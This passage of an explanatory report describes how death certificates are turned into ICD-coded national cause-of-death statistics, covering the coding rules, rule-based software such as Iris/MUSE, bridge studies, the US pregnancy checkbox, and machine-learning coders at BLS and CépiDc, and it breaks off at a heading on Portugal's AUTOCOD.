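# AI in official cause-of-death statistics: accuracy, human review and responsibility for machine-suggested codes

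## How a death certificate becomes a national statistic

Cause-of-death statistics count how many people in a country died of each disease or injury in a given year. Governments build them from death certificates. A certifier (a doctor, nurse, coroner or medical examiner) writes down the causes of death in ordinary medical language. A statistical office then turns those words into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's standard list, so that deaths from different hospitals, years and countries can go into the same table. Trained coders once did all of this coding by hand. Rule-based software now does much of it, and some offices use machine-learning models, trained on certificates coded in earlier years, to choose the code that enters the official count.

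The French system is a convenient example because the office that runs it has published its procedure in detail. That office is CépiDc, the centre for epidemiology on medical causes of death at Inserm, the national institute for medical research. In *Les statistiques sur les causes de décès*, Coudin and Robert (2024) trace the statistic to 1886, when a government circular told the mayors of larger towns to report deaths from seven infectious diseases every fortnight. The first international list of causes of death, in 1900, had 179 headings. ICD-10, which France has used since 2000, has about 12,000 headings and 16,000 codes.

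### What the certifier writes

A 55-year-old woman dies in 2017, and the certifier records a natural death with four causes, one to a line. Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023), in their *Methodological note on final 2018-2019 cause of death data*, give this certificate as an example, together with its codes:

| Line | Certifier's words | ICD-10 code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiorespiratory arrest | R09.2 |
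| 2 | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | J90 |
| 3 | Lung metastases | C78.0 |
| 4 | Breast cancer | C50.9 |

France uses the international form, on which Part 1 has four lines. The immediate cause of death goes at the top, and each condition is "due to" the one beneath it. Here, the certifier is stating that breast cancer spread to the lungs, the metastases produced the effusion, and the effusion led to the arrest. Part 2, empty here, is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of that chain. The example is tidier than most real certificates. Falissard, Morgand and colleagues (2020) found in *A Deep Artificial Neural Network−Based Model for Prediction of Underlying Cause* that French certifiers used the fourth line less than 20% of the time between 2000 and 2015.

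Certifiers write in free text, with no pre-filled answers, as the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends. They often abbreviate. "K" stands for cancer, and "IRA" can mean either acute kidney failure or acute respiratory failure, depending on the context. What they write is a medical judgement and may be mistaken. The American form also records a medical judgement. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) manual, *Instructions for Classifying the Underlying Cause of Death, 2026* (2026), the form's medical section exists to obtain "the opinion of the certifier" on how the causes relate to one another.

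A French death certificate has two parts. The administrative part, which names the deceased, goes to the funeral operator and the town hall, which draws up the civil record of the death. The medical part has no name on it and goes to CépiDc, either electronically or, if the certifier used paper, through a contractor whose staff enter the text by voice. Health establishments have had to use the electronic form since 2022, with some exceptions, but at the start of 2024 only a little over 40% of certificates were electronic. The Ministère de la Santé's *Décret no 2026-697 du 28 juillet 2026* (2026) has since set out how town halls are to receive electronic certificates.

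### From four codes to one

The first of two coding tasks is to give every condition on the certificate its own code. Together, these codes are called the multiple causes. French certificates from 2021 had 3.5 codes on average, and 15% had six or more. A code can only be as specific as the certifier's wording. Breast cancer is coded C50.9 if the certifier gives no further detail, but C50.4 if they specify the upper outer quadrant.

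The second task is to pick one of those conditions as the underlying cause of death, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. For a violent or accidental death, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. Most published tables count only the underlying cause. Coders and software pick it by following a fixed procedure in the instruction volume of WHO's *International Classification of Diseases*. The first eight steps, labelled SP1 to SP8, find the "starting point" of the chain.

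SP1 applies to certificates with a single condition, and SP2 to those that use only one line of Part 1. The example fits neither, so the coder moves to SP3, which checks whether the first condition on the lowest used line could have caused everything above it. Each line does not have to cause the one directly above. Breast cancer can cause lung metastases, a pleural effusion and a cardiorespiratory arrest, so it becomes the tentative starting point. The coder skips SP4 and SP5, which are for certificates that fail this test.

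At SP6 the coder looks for another condition, on the same line, lower down or in Part 2, that obviously caused the breast cancer, and finds none. At SP7 the coder would set aside a vague condition such as respiratory failure, and at SP8 one that is unlikely to kill, such as hearing loss, but breast cancer is neither. The coder then checks for special instructions that replace the starting point with another code, a process called modification. None applies, so C50.9 remains the underlying cause. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* keeps a sequence of eight steps with the same labels, so the same logic will apply under the new classification.

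A less well completed certificate could have led to the same underlying cause. Suppose the certifier had ended Part 1 at lung metastases and put breast cancer in Part 2. SP3 would then select the metastases, and SP6 would change the selection to the breast cancer that obviously caused them. WHO gives a similar example, with liver metastases in Part 1 and stomach cancer in Part 2, and selects stomach cancer.

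In other cases, the order of a few words decides the result. One WHO example has bronchopneumonia on the first line, "cerebral infarction and liver metastases" on the second, and "atherosclerosis and stomach cancer" on the third. Atherosclerosis cannot cause liver metastases, so SP3 fails, and SP4 selects the start of the first chain mentioned, which is atherosclerosis. If the certifier had written "stomach cancer and atherosclerosis", stomach cancer would have explained every line above it and passed SP3. The death would then have been counted as a cancer death instead of a circulatory death.

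The procedure can also overrule the certifier. Coudin and Robert describe a certificate with heart failure on the last line, beneath a flu-like illness. Heart failure cannot cause flu, so the flu-like illness becomes the underlying cause. The modification step can override even a clear sequence. If a certifier reports a heart attack due to coronary atherosclerosis due to generalized atherosclerosis, the chain starts with generalized atherosclerosis, but the special instructions lead step by step to the heart attack as the underlying cause. WHO says the aim is "the most useful mortality statistics possible", and coders must apply the instructions whether or not a physician would agree with the result. The underlying cause is therefore a statistical classification of a medical opinion rather than a finding about why a particular person died.

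### Who signs what

Three different people or bodies take responsibility along the way, and each answers for something different.

The certifier is responsible for the medical statement. In France, only doctors could certify deaths for a long time. Nurses may now do so too, after a trial from April 2024 to April 2025 that a social security law then made permanent across the country, according to AP-HP's *Rapport sur le bilan quantitatif et qualitatif de l’expérimentation de la rédaction* (2025), a notice from the Paris public hospitals. If the cause becomes known only later, the doctor who carried out the investigation or forensic autopsy fills in a supplementary medical part, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Certificats de décès*. Coders do not amend the certificate.

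Responsibility for the classification is harder to assign to a named person. CépiDc first runs each certificate through Iris/MUSE, a rule-based system that about thirty countries use. Coders handle many of the certificates it rejects. They correct and simplify the wording without changing its substance, and they pass delicate cases to senior coders, called nosologists in France, and finally to the centre's experts. But since 2015 the team has checked only the improbable or sensitive cases among those the software codes by itself. If Iris/MUSE codes the breast cancer certificate without trouble, a coder may well never look at it. The procedure that Coudin and Robert describe has no step where a person signs the individual code, C50.9, and the office in effect approves the process that produced it.

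An institution gives the final sign-off, which covers the published figures. CépiDc has been a national statistical authority since 2017, so it produces official statistics under European rules on quality, definitions and deadlines. For the deaths of 2024, CépiDc (2026) planned to finish coding at the end of February 2026 and to spend the first half of the year on validation and release. The results appeared that June in a study by Drees (2026), the health ministry's statistics department, and in a longer article, *Grandes causes de mortalité et principales causes associées en France en 2024*, by Fouillet, Aubineau and colleagues (2026) from CépiDc, Drees and the national public health agency. Rule-based software had coded 64% of the 2024 deaths, an AI method 21% and people 15%.

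The published table does not show the detail of the certificate. Fouillet and colleagues group the codes by the European shortlist, Eurostat's list of 86 causes, where C50.9 and C50.4 both count as breast cancer. A woman who died in 2024 with the certificate above would be counted among 641,046 deaths, 12,907 deaths from breast cancer, and 3,363 breast cancer deaths before the age of 65. Her effusion and metastases would not appear in the article's figures on associated causes either, because those figures cover only the conditions listed in Part 2. The individual records that CépiDc supplies each year to the national health data system keep all the codes.

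The United States divides the work similarly, but with an extra layer of government. Physicians, medical examiners and coroners certify deaths, state registrars collect the certificates, and NCHS has coded all causes of death for the country since 2011 (Anderson, 2023, *Implementation of ICD-11 for mortality*). NCHS then publishes the national figures.

### Whether the code changes anything for the family

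In France, a wrong code almost certainly would not change the dead woman's papers or affect her family's dealings with the authorities, which rely on the administrative part of the certificate. A valid certificate allows the undertaker to close the coffin and the burial to go ahead. The town hall draws up the civil record without waiting for a code, which may come more than a year later. The medical part reaches CépiDc without a name, and French law limits its use to health surveillance, official statistics, public health research and the national health data system. Coudin and Robert list these purposes, and none concerns a particular family's affairs, such as an inheritance or an insurance claim. No step sends C50.9 back to the town hall. A wrong code would distort a total and possibly a researcher's dataset.

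In the United States, NCHS codes from the certifier's words but then returns the codes to the states, so the French answer may not apply. Anderson does not say what the states do with the codes, or whether a code can ever appear on a copy of the certificate that a relative requests.

### Counting right and wrong codes

A statistics office publishes total deaths for each cause, so it needs to know how well its coding works for each cause as well as overall. Zambetta and colleagues use three standard measures. Precision is the share of correct assignments among the deaths the system assigned to a cause. Recall is the share of correct assignments among the deaths that belong to that cause. The F-measure combines the two.

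Imagine 100 certificates, of which coders have placed 10 under breast cancer. A machine places 8 there, and 6 of those are among the coders' 10. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The F-measure is the harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

People prefer the harmonic mean to a simple average here because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A machine that put all 100 certificates under breast cancer would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. The simple average would be 0.55, which makes the machine look better than it is, while the F-measure would be 0.18.

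The same small example shows that a machine can score well overall and still produce a poor total. The first machine disagrees with the coders about whether a death was from breast cancer on only 6 of 100 certificates (2 wrongly included, 4 missed), so agreement is 94%. Yet it counts 8 breast cancer deaths where the coders counted 10, an undercount of a fifth. A total can also be right when some of the individual codes are wrong. A machine that assigned 10 certificates to breast cancer and got 7 of them right would produce the correct total, even though the other 3 were wrongly included.

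### What the totals are for, and why offices automate

Epidemiologists, statisticians and demographers use the totals to rank health problems, follow them over time and compare regions and social groups. Health ministries use them to set priorities. The totals can reveal small shifts. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that, in provisional American figures for 2025, influenza and pneumonia rose from the eleventh leading cause of death to the eighth, while suicide fell from tenth to eleventh although the number of suicides barely changed.

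Mortality statistics lose much of their value if they arrive late. NCHS normally publishes final data eleven months after the year ends, and EU countries have 24 months to send theirs to Eurostat. Manual coding slows the process. In 2023 NCHS returned automatically coded records in less than a day, while the roughly 15% that needed a person took one to two weeks. Manual coding is also expensive, and Falissard and colleagues point out that it can vary between countries and over time, which undermines the comparisons the ICD is meant to allow.

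Iris/MUSE failed to code 38% of French certificates for deaths in 2018 and 2019. The French centre, CépiDc, did not have enough coders to work through those certificates in the usual way.

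## Rule-based coding since the 1960s

Iris/MUSE rejects a certificate that contains a phrase or a combination of diseases its tables do not resolve. All rule-based systems have this limit because they do not learn from past certificates. They apply decisions people made beforehand about which words correspond to which code and which diseases can cause which others. The first such system was American, and NCHS's *About the Mortality Medical Data System* dates the start of the work to 1967.

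### From ACME to Iris/MUSE

Robert Israel (1992), in *Automation of Mortality Data Coding and Processing in the United States*, explains why NCHS, where he was an associate director, wanted a computer to code causes of death. Coders took a long time to train and were hard to keep. The way they applied the rules varied from coder to coder and changed over the years. They also usually recorded only the underlying cause, so the statistics left out the other causes on the certificate.

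The central program, ACME (Automated Classification of Medical Entities), at first only selected the underlying cause of death. A coder still read the certificate, gave every condition an ICD code and recorded its position, for example as the first condition on the third line. That took less training than choosing an underlying cause. ACME then applied the international selection rules in order, followed by the modification rules, to select a single code. It kept the other codes, and NCHS has data on multiple causes for every year from 1968.

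Most of the difficulty lay in the decision tables. Coders had followed general guidance on which diseases lead to which and used their judgement for the rest. A program needs an answer for every pair of codes that may occur, so NCHS had to decide those relationships one by one for each rule. The ACME decision tables for 2008, listed in NCHS's *Instruction manuals*, fill 1,222 pages.

Writing the rules into tables made the coding consistent and let users look up the assumptions behind a figure. But a wrong table entry affects every certificate with that combination of codes, whereas a coder's mistake may affect only one. To catch such errors, NCHS coded a sample of records by hand and reviewed each disagreement with ACME. If the table was wrong, staff corrected it and, if the error was serious enough, reprocessed the earlier records.

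Later programs also took over coding the certifier's words. SuperMICAR converted them into reference numbers, which MICAR converted into ICD codes for ACME. NCHS has since replaced these programs with MedCoder, which uses machine learning.

Sweden, France and Hungary also built coding systems, according to *Quality comparison of electronic versus paper death certificates in France, 2010*. All were compatible with the American one, but each depended on the language of its certificates. Iris avoided this problem by separating the language from the rules, so each country supplies its own dictionary and all share the same decision tables.

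Iris relied on the American components up to version 4. The United States then stopped updating ACME because of cost and staffing, and version 5 of Iris introduced a replacement, MUSE (the Multicausal and Unicausal Selection Engine). *The Swedish cause of death register* (Brooke, Talbäck and colleagues, 2017) records that Sweden adopted ACME in 1987, software to process the certifier's wording in 1992, Iris in 2012 and MUSE in 2017.

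### How the software codes a certificate

Suppose the certifier in the breast cancer example had written "CA breast" on the bottom line and "lung mets" on the line above. Iris would first standardise the text, using a replacement table that turns "CA" into "cancer" and "mets" into "metastases" and puts the words into a regular order. This keeps the dictionary small. If certifiers write "cancer" in three ways and combine it with 50 organs, standardisation reduces the dictionary from 150 entries to 50 and requires only two replacements.

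Iris then looks up each phrase in the dictionary, where "breast cancer" is coded as C50.9 and "lung metastases" as C78.0. A phrase gets the same code every time it occurs. The office has to build this dictionary from what its own certifiers write. Peru's contains 12,246 terms, according to *Automated coding and selection of causes of death in Peru* (Vargas-Herrera, Miki and colleagues, 2023). The Philippines, where doctors certify in English, borrowed the British dictionary and added local expressions. Without a suitable dictionary, Iris can code few expressions. In an Irish research project, *Linking death registration and survey data*, it coded only 18% of 1,605 diagnostic expressions.

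Once every condition has a code, MUSE follows the same steps as a coder, applying the decision tables to select C50.9. In about 20% of cases in Sweden, the final underlying cause differs from the one the certifier indicated.

The last step is to accept or reject the certificate. *Automated mortality coding for improved health policy in the Philippines* describes two main kinds of reject. In a "code" reject, the dictionary has no entry for a phrase, perhaps only because of a typing error. Many Philippine doctors wrote "community-acquired pneumonia high-risk", which was in neither the dictionary nor the ICD. In an "ACME maybe", every condition has a code, but the tables mark a causal link as uncertain, so an expert coder has to decide. A coder can correct most code rejects quickly and run the certificate again.

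Acceptance means only that the program found a code for every phrase and a rule for every link. If the certifier named the wrong disease in terms Iris can code, Iris codes the wrong disease. Some accepted codes also need manual review because the tables handle certain subjects poorly. When the German Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), which hosts the Iris Institute's secretariat, released the 2021 tables, it told users to revise four groups by hand. BfArM's *New Iris version and decision tables available* lists them: disorders following medical procedures, complications of care, the after-effects of such complications, and everything to do with pregnancy and childbirth.

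### DORIS and the move to ICD-11

WHO has built its own tool for ICD-11, DORIS (Digital Open Rule Integrated cause of death Selection). It does the same job as Iris/MUSE, and countries can use it on the web, on a desktop computer or inside their own systems. The desktop version converts text to codes and grades each match. It can also check the certificate for inconsistencies before it computes the underlying cause, and it marks the certificates it rejects. A report lists the rules that led to the result, much as Iris stores an explanation with each code.

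DORIS grades its matches and can assign a code even when a match is doubtful. This is its main practical difference from a plain dictionary, which either contains a phrase or does not. WHO's *DORIS Desktop User Guide* suggests that experts check the automatic conversions, especially those not graded as good, and describes a button for filtering them. Because the check is only suggested, each office has to make it part of its own procedure. DHIS2's *ICD-11 COD App*, a certificate-entry tool that incorporates DORIS, also lets the user select the underlying cause by hand.

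Iris has moved to ICD-11 as well. BfArM's *Iris version 6 is available for ICD-11 mortality coding* presents version 6.1 as ready for routine statistics, although WHO's expert group on mortality coding has yet to decide some rules for multiple causes. Offices can connect this version to WHO's coding tool instead of writing a new dictionary, but BfArM asks them to verify each result the tool returns.

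### What offices gained

Before the Philippine Statistics Authority adopted Iris in 2017, its 30 coders handled about 580,000 certificates a year, or more than 19,000 each, and statistics took two to three years to appear. The 2017 data were ready by January 2019, almost a year earlier than manual coding would have allowed. The coders were still busy, because Iris rejected 38% of certificates in the first test batch and around half in the batches from 2018 for which figures exist.

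Other countries report rather different shares. Eynstone-Hinkins and Moran (2022), of Australia's statistics bureau, give the Australian figure in *Enhancing Australian Mortality Data to Meet Future Health Information Demands*.

| Country | Date of figure | Coded without a person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Deaths in 2009 | 17% in the first batch, 69% in the last | Vargas-Herrera and colleagues |
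| Sweden | Article from 2017 | About 50% | Brooke and colleagues |
| Peru | Deaths in 2016 | 69.6% | Vargas-Herrera and colleagues |
| Peru | Deaths in 2019 | 78.8% | Vargas-Herrera and colleagues |
| Australia | Article from 2022 | About 65% of doctor-certified deaths | Eynstone-Hinkins and Moran |

The table can't be used to rank offices. The Australian share excludes the roughly 12% of deaths that go to a coroner, most of which people code by hand. Including them would lower the share to around 57%. An office can also raise its share by accepting vaguer terms, which doesn't improve quality.

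The Peruvian figures show why small gaps in a dictionary matter so much. For deaths in 2019, Iris found a code for 92.7% of medical terms, yet it produced an underlying cause for only 78.8% of certificates. The average certificate had 3.09 terms, and one unknown term is usually enough for a reject. If unknown terms fell at random, the share of certificates with none would be:

0.927^3.09 ≈ 0.79

This is almost exactly what happened. The same calculation for 2016, with 87.2% of terms coded and 2.62 terms per certificate, gives 70%, and the actual share was 69.6%. Peru's share of coded terms rose by less than six percentage points, which raised its share of coded certificates by about nine points.

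Vargas-Herrera and colleagues connect the improvement with the spread of online certificates, whose share rose from under 1% to 79%. The correlation is 0.95, but it is based on four yearly figures, and the dictionary was growing over the same period. Better typing and a better dictionary probably both helped. In the Netherlands, the rise from 17% to 69% followed a series of improvements to the dictionary. Of the certificates that Iris still rejected there, 76% failed because of problems with the text or its coding, and only 12% because the program could not select an underlying cause.

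### Bridge coding

A new coding method can make a disease appear to rise or fall when nothing has changed in the population. Offices measure this effect with bridge coding, in which they code the same deaths by both the old and new methods and compare the results. Suppose coders assign 100 deaths to pneumonia and the software, working from the same certificates, assigns 80. The comparability ratio, as the Philippine study defines it, is the manual count divided by the automated count, here 1.25. If recorded pneumonia deaths then fall from 10,000 to 8,000 in the year of the switch, the change in method explains the whole fall.

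When Statistics Netherlands introduced Iris, it compared the software's codes with manual coding. For 78% of the certificates that Iris coded without intervention, the underlying cause matched the manual one to the fourth digit of the ICD-10 code. The other 22% were not necessarily software errors, because human coders also disagree with one another. Vargas-Herrera and colleagues put agreement between coders at nearly 80% in countries that make an effort to train and retain them.

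Software makes the same choice every time, so its errors don't cancel out in the published totals as random disagreements between coders often do. Dutch certifiers often gave cachexia (severe wasting), dehydration or delirium as the direct cause of death. If such a condition did not fit into a causal chain, Iris selected it as the underlying cause. The Dutch study found changes in the frequency of major causes, and recommended accepting some of them to allow comparison with other countries and correcting those that were artefacts of the software.

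The Philippine comparison covered January to May 2017, when the office coded 207,508 certificates with Iris and 215,693 by hand. The two methods matched on 76% of underlying causes at the three-digit level. This is a looser test than the Dutch one because codes that differ only in the fourth digit count as a match. The manual set was about 4% larger, so unless the study adjusted for this, identical coding would have produced a manual-to-Iris ratio of about 1.04 rather than 1.

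The largest change concerned murders. Philippine coders had a rule to put every gun homicide under handguns (X93), whether or not the certificate named the weapon. Iris correctly used the code for an unspecified gun (X95) instead. The ratio for X95 was 0.57. It would have been close to zero if the coders had always followed their rule, so they seem to have applied it unevenly.

Bridge coding does not explain every later change in a series. Philippine deaths from assault fell by 16% between 2017 and 2018 and by another 11% the following year. The study could not determine whether fewer people were killed, whether police and coroners had changed their reporting, or whether Iris had introduced an error.

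A change in coding rules or software can cause a break in a mortality series. Brooke and colleagues cite a study that applied ICD-10 rules to deaths already coded under ICD-9 and found 13% more deaths with HIV as the underlying cause. *Mortality statistics, England and Wales* reports the effect of the Iris software, for which statisticians ran a bridge study before users had to interpret the new figures.

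### The pregnancy checkbox

Software can follow a sensible rule exactly and still produce a misleading total. The best-known example is the US maternal mortality figures, which count women who die of a cause related to their pregnancy, either during it or within 42 days of its end.

Certifiers often failed to mention a pregnancy, so the older figures missed many maternal deaths. The 2003 revision of the standard US certificate therefore added a checkbox on whether the woman was pregnant when she died or had been pregnant in the previous year. States adopted it at different times, the last in 2017. Under the coding rules of the period, a tick for a current or very recent pregnancy was enough to give most deaths from disease a maternal code. A certificate listing only heart disease would be coded as O99.4, circulatory disease complicating pregnancy, even if the certifier had written nothing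 about a pregnancy.

The rule can overcount maternal deaths because they are rare and certifiers can easily tick the wrong box. In a hypothetical group of 20,000 women who die of disease, 100 die from causes related to pregnancy. Certifiers tick the box for all 100 and, by mistake, for 1% of the other 19,900. The statistics then show 299 maternal deaths, of which 199 are false. Recall is perfect, but precision is only 0.33. The problem is worse among older women because they have fewer pregnancies and die far more often from other diseases.

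States added the box at different times, which also made the trend hard to interpret. As each state added it, recorded maternal deaths there went up, raising the national rate. NCHS published no official national rate for the years after 2007 until it resumed with 2018 deaths, using a new method. Under this method, a ticked box is still enough to code a death as maternal for women under 45, but for women aged 45 and over the written causes must mention the pregnancy.

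The new method gave 658 maternal deaths in 2018, a rate of 17.4 per 100,000 live births. NCHS also coded the same year's deaths without the checkbox, as in a bridge study, and got 8.7, close to the 2002 rate of 8.9, so the new question caused much of the apparent rise since 2002. Neither 2018 figure is the true rate, because coding without the checkbox misses deaths that certifiers failed to describe as maternal, and coding with it includes some boxes ticked by mistake. The age limit reduces the false cases but misses a few real ones.

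Offices that move to ICD-11 face the same choice. According to WHO's *Release Notes for Doris Desktop*, DORIS has used the certificate's pregnancy field since version 1.0, so its results also depend on how carefully certifiers fill in that field.

### Who answered for the codes

The people who maintained the tables were responsible for the rules. At NCHS, staff had to approve each change to the ACME tables, and a printout marked the new entries so that someone could check them by eye. For Iris, several countries share this work. BfArM's *Iris Institute* lists a Core Group of institutions from Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, the United States, and England and Wales.

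The group's decisions can be very specific. When WHO introduced emergency codes for COVID-19, the group discussed the matter with WHO's expert group and prepared tables that count a death as due to COVID-19 itself if "post COVID-19 condition" is selected as the underlying cause. Every office that installed the tables then counted such deaths in the same way.

The maintainers bear little legal liability for mistakes. Under its *Terms and conditions for downloading*, BfArM is liable for errors in Iris only in cases of intent or gross negligence, and then only for immediate damage. Similarly, WHO's *Mortality Digitalization* offers countries the rules and tools and leaves them to plan "roles, processes, accountability".

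The office that adopted the software was responsible for the results. It wrote or adapted the dictionary, decided which accepted codes to check, and released the figures. The French office, for example, checks accepted codes that are improbable or sensitive. The Philippine office has reviewed its data for plausibility each year before publication.

Coders were responsible for the certificates that the software rejected and they corrected or settled. Usually no individual was responsible for the code on a certificate the software accepted. If that code was wrong, the office could still find and correct the dictionary entry or table line that had produced it, then rerun the affected certificates.

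## Statistical offices adopt machine learning, 2014 to 2022

A machine-learning model estimates which words go with which codes from records that people have already coded, so nobody has to write its tables by hand. By the 2010s, statistical offices held millions of these records. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began using a model to assign official codes for workplace injuries with its 2014 survey, and offices that code deaths followed within a few years.

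### Workplace injuries

Employers in the annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses describe about 300,000 incidents, each in a few lines of text. In one example, a sanitation worker mopping a gym slipped on the wet floor and fractured an arm. BLS codes the worker's occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the part of the body (arm), the event (fall) and the source (floor). A sixth code records a secondary source if there is one.

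People once assigned all the codes in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of workplace injuries, and the first round of coding alone took about 25,000 hours a year. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, by the BLS economist Measure, shows that hand-written rules would not have helped much because people in the same occupation have many different job titles. The 2011 survey included 10,325 janitors and cleaners with more than 2,000 job titles, and in over 80% of cases the title contained neither "janitor" nor "cleaner". The paper also cites an earlier comparison on census records, in which a rule-based coder took 192 person-months to build, while a machine-learning coder took four and performed better.

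BLS started with logistic regression. This method gives each word, and some pairs of words, a weight for every possible code. The weights of the words in a description add up to a score for each code, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(code) = e^(score of that code) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all codes

Suppose only two codes are possible, janitor and cook. "Mopping" adds 2 to the score for janitor, and "kitchen" adds 1 to the score for cook. For a description with both words, the probability of janitor is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. In training, the computer adjusts these weights to make the codes people gave to past cases as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps it from fitting the quirks of individual records.

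In the first test, Measure trained the model on about 260,000 cases from 2011 and tried it on 1,000 others. Trained coders also recoded those 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes. The model matched the original occupation code 77.5% of the time, and the coders matched it 64.4% of the time. For the other four types of code tested, the model's match rate was one to four percentage points higher than the coders'. This comparison favoured the model, because the codes it was trained on came from the same process as the codes used to score it.

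*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) used a better standard. Three experts from different regions independently coded each of the 1,000 cases, and the national office settled their disagreements. Measure compared the resulting codes with those from the original manual process, which included automatic checks and two levels of review, and with those from two models trained on about 1.3 million cases. The newer model was a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of adjustable calculations and can take account of word order. As an example of the older model's difficulties, Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, gives "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man", which single words cannot distinguish.

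| Type of code | Manual process, 2011 | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | No model | 85.0% |

The percentages show how often each method matched the experts' final code. The network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process, but rare codes remained hard for both. Measure also averaged the F-measure over all codes, which gave rare and common codes equal weight. For event codes, this average was only 44% for the network and 32% for the manual process.

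Some errors come from the descriptions being coded. An employer may give the occupation as "firefighter/paramedic", although the classification has separate codes for the two jobs. Pairs of experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time before the national office intervened.

### Choosing which codes to automate

BLS could use the model for part of the survey and its coders for the rest, because the model's probabilities served as confidence scores and were close to the actual share of correct codes. A code with a probability of 0.4 is wrong about six times in ten, so a coder may well do better, but a coder probably will not improve on a code with a probability of 0.95.

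In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure describes how BLS looked for the threshold with the best overall coding quality, which need not be the one that saves the most work. Staff tried values between 0 and 100%. At each one, they used the model's code if its probability was above the threshold and the human code otherwise, then compared the combined set with the experts' codes. BLS also held back a sample of cases so it could keep reassessing the model.

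The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) at first used the model only to review codes. For 2014, the model assigned 26% of occupation codes. BLS extended it to the nature of the injury and the part of the body in 2015, and to the event and source in 2016. By 2019 the model was assigning about 85% of all codes, across all six types, according to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*.

The share has not risen every year since. For 2020, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the illness was new and common. BLS then added these cases to the training data, and the share reached about 92% for 2021 and 2022. It fell to 81% for 2023, when BLS adopted a new version of its injury classification. Staff had to convert the codes in the training data to the new version, and some old codes had no clear equivalent. Offices that move from ICD-10 to ICD-11 will have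 the same problem.

Since 2021 BLS has used a transformer, the type of neural network that now underlies most language models. BLS takes an open-source model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on injury reports. Oh warns that the original training text includes unfiltered material from the internet, so the model may have inherited biases that BLS still has to measure.

### French networks for death certificates

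CépiDc built separate research models for the two steps of coding a death certificate and started with the second, selecting the underlying cause.

The 2020 network by Falissard and colleagues used the ICD-10 codes that coders or software had already given to the conditions, not the certifier's words. The codes were arranged in a grid with one row for each line of the certificate. The network also used the person's age and sex, and the year of death, which matters because coding rules change. It estimated the probability that each of 7,404 codes was the underlying cause and picked the most probable.

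The team trained the model on about 8.6 million death certificates from 2000 to 2015 and tested it on 80,000 others. It selected the same underlying cause as the official database for 97.8% of the test certificates. Iris, using the same coded conditions, matched the database for 74.5% of them, counting rejected certificates as failures, and for 92.5% of the certificates it accepted.

The codes in the database came from coders or from Iris, and some are wrong. The team gave 96 of the network's 1,777 mismatches to the doctor who has the final say on underlying causes in France. She agreed with the network on 39, with the database on 36 and with neither on 21. About 30% of the network's errors involved exceptions in the coding rules, such as codes that the ICD does not accept as an underlying cause. Falissard and colleagues therefore suggested combining the network with a rule-based system.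 In 66% of mismatches, the network's second-ranked code matched the one in the database.

They also used the network to investigate a strange dip in French overdose deaths. For 2012, the official count was lower than the count in a separate register, even though that register covers only some overdose deaths. The team recoded every certificate from 2000 to 2015 as if the person had died in 2015, so that the same rules applied throughout. The dip became much smaller, and the 2012 count no longer fell below the register's. This suggests that inconsistent coding caused part of the dip, although the team did not report checking the recoded certificates one by one.

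The second French model handled the first step, turning the certificate's text into ICD-10 codes. In *Neural Translation and Automated Recognition of ICD-10 Medical Entities From Natural Language* (2022), Falissard, Morgand and colleagues treated this task as translation from French into a sequence of codes. Their system combined seven transformers. Its input was the certifier's text, the deceased's age and sex, the year, and whether the certificate was on paper or electronic.

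The system produces one code at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones:

P(all codes | text) = P(code 1 | text) × P(code 2 | text, code 1) × P(code 3 | text, codes 1 and 2) × …

This is useful because the right code for one condition can depend on another. For example, a haematoma is coded as an injury if the certificate also reports an external cause such as a fall, and as a circulatory disease if it doesn't.

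After training on 3.2 million certificates from 2011 to 2016, the system had an F-measure of 0.943 on 30,000 test certificates. On the electronic ones alone it scored 0.952, compared with 0.825 for the best earlier system on similar data. On paper certificates it scored 0.942. In about a tenth of these, data-entry staff had replaced a word they could not read with an exclamation mark. Coders can often guess such a word from the context or ask the certifier, but the model had only the exclamation mark. On paper certificates without an exclamation mark, the F-measure was 0.962.

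Results were much worse for some causes. The system missed 5% of the codes in the database for circulatory diseases, 23.5% for external causes such as accidents, and a third for pregnancy and childbirth. Half the pregnancy and childbirth codes it assigned were wrong. These codes are so rare on French certificates that coders could easily check every one the system assigns, but finding the ones it has missed is harder.

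The F-measure also ignores the order of the codes. A system that finds the right two codes but reverses them still gets a perfect score, although the order can change the underlying cause, as it does for "stomach cancer and atherosclerosis". Small gaps also add up over a whole certificate, as they did with Peru's dictionary. The system found 93.7% of the codes in the database, so if a certificate has 3.5 codes and the misses fall at random, the chance of finding every code is 0.937^3.5, or about 80%. Only some of the missed codes would affect the underlying cause.

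As at BLS, a confidence score could help divide the work between the system and human coders. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system could code about 80% of certificates with an F-measure of 0.98, and coders would handle the rest. Some of those certificates require knowledge of the world as well as of the ICD. For example, a person found dead at the bottom of a staircase has probably fallen, but the certifier may not say so.

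### AUTOCOD in Portugal

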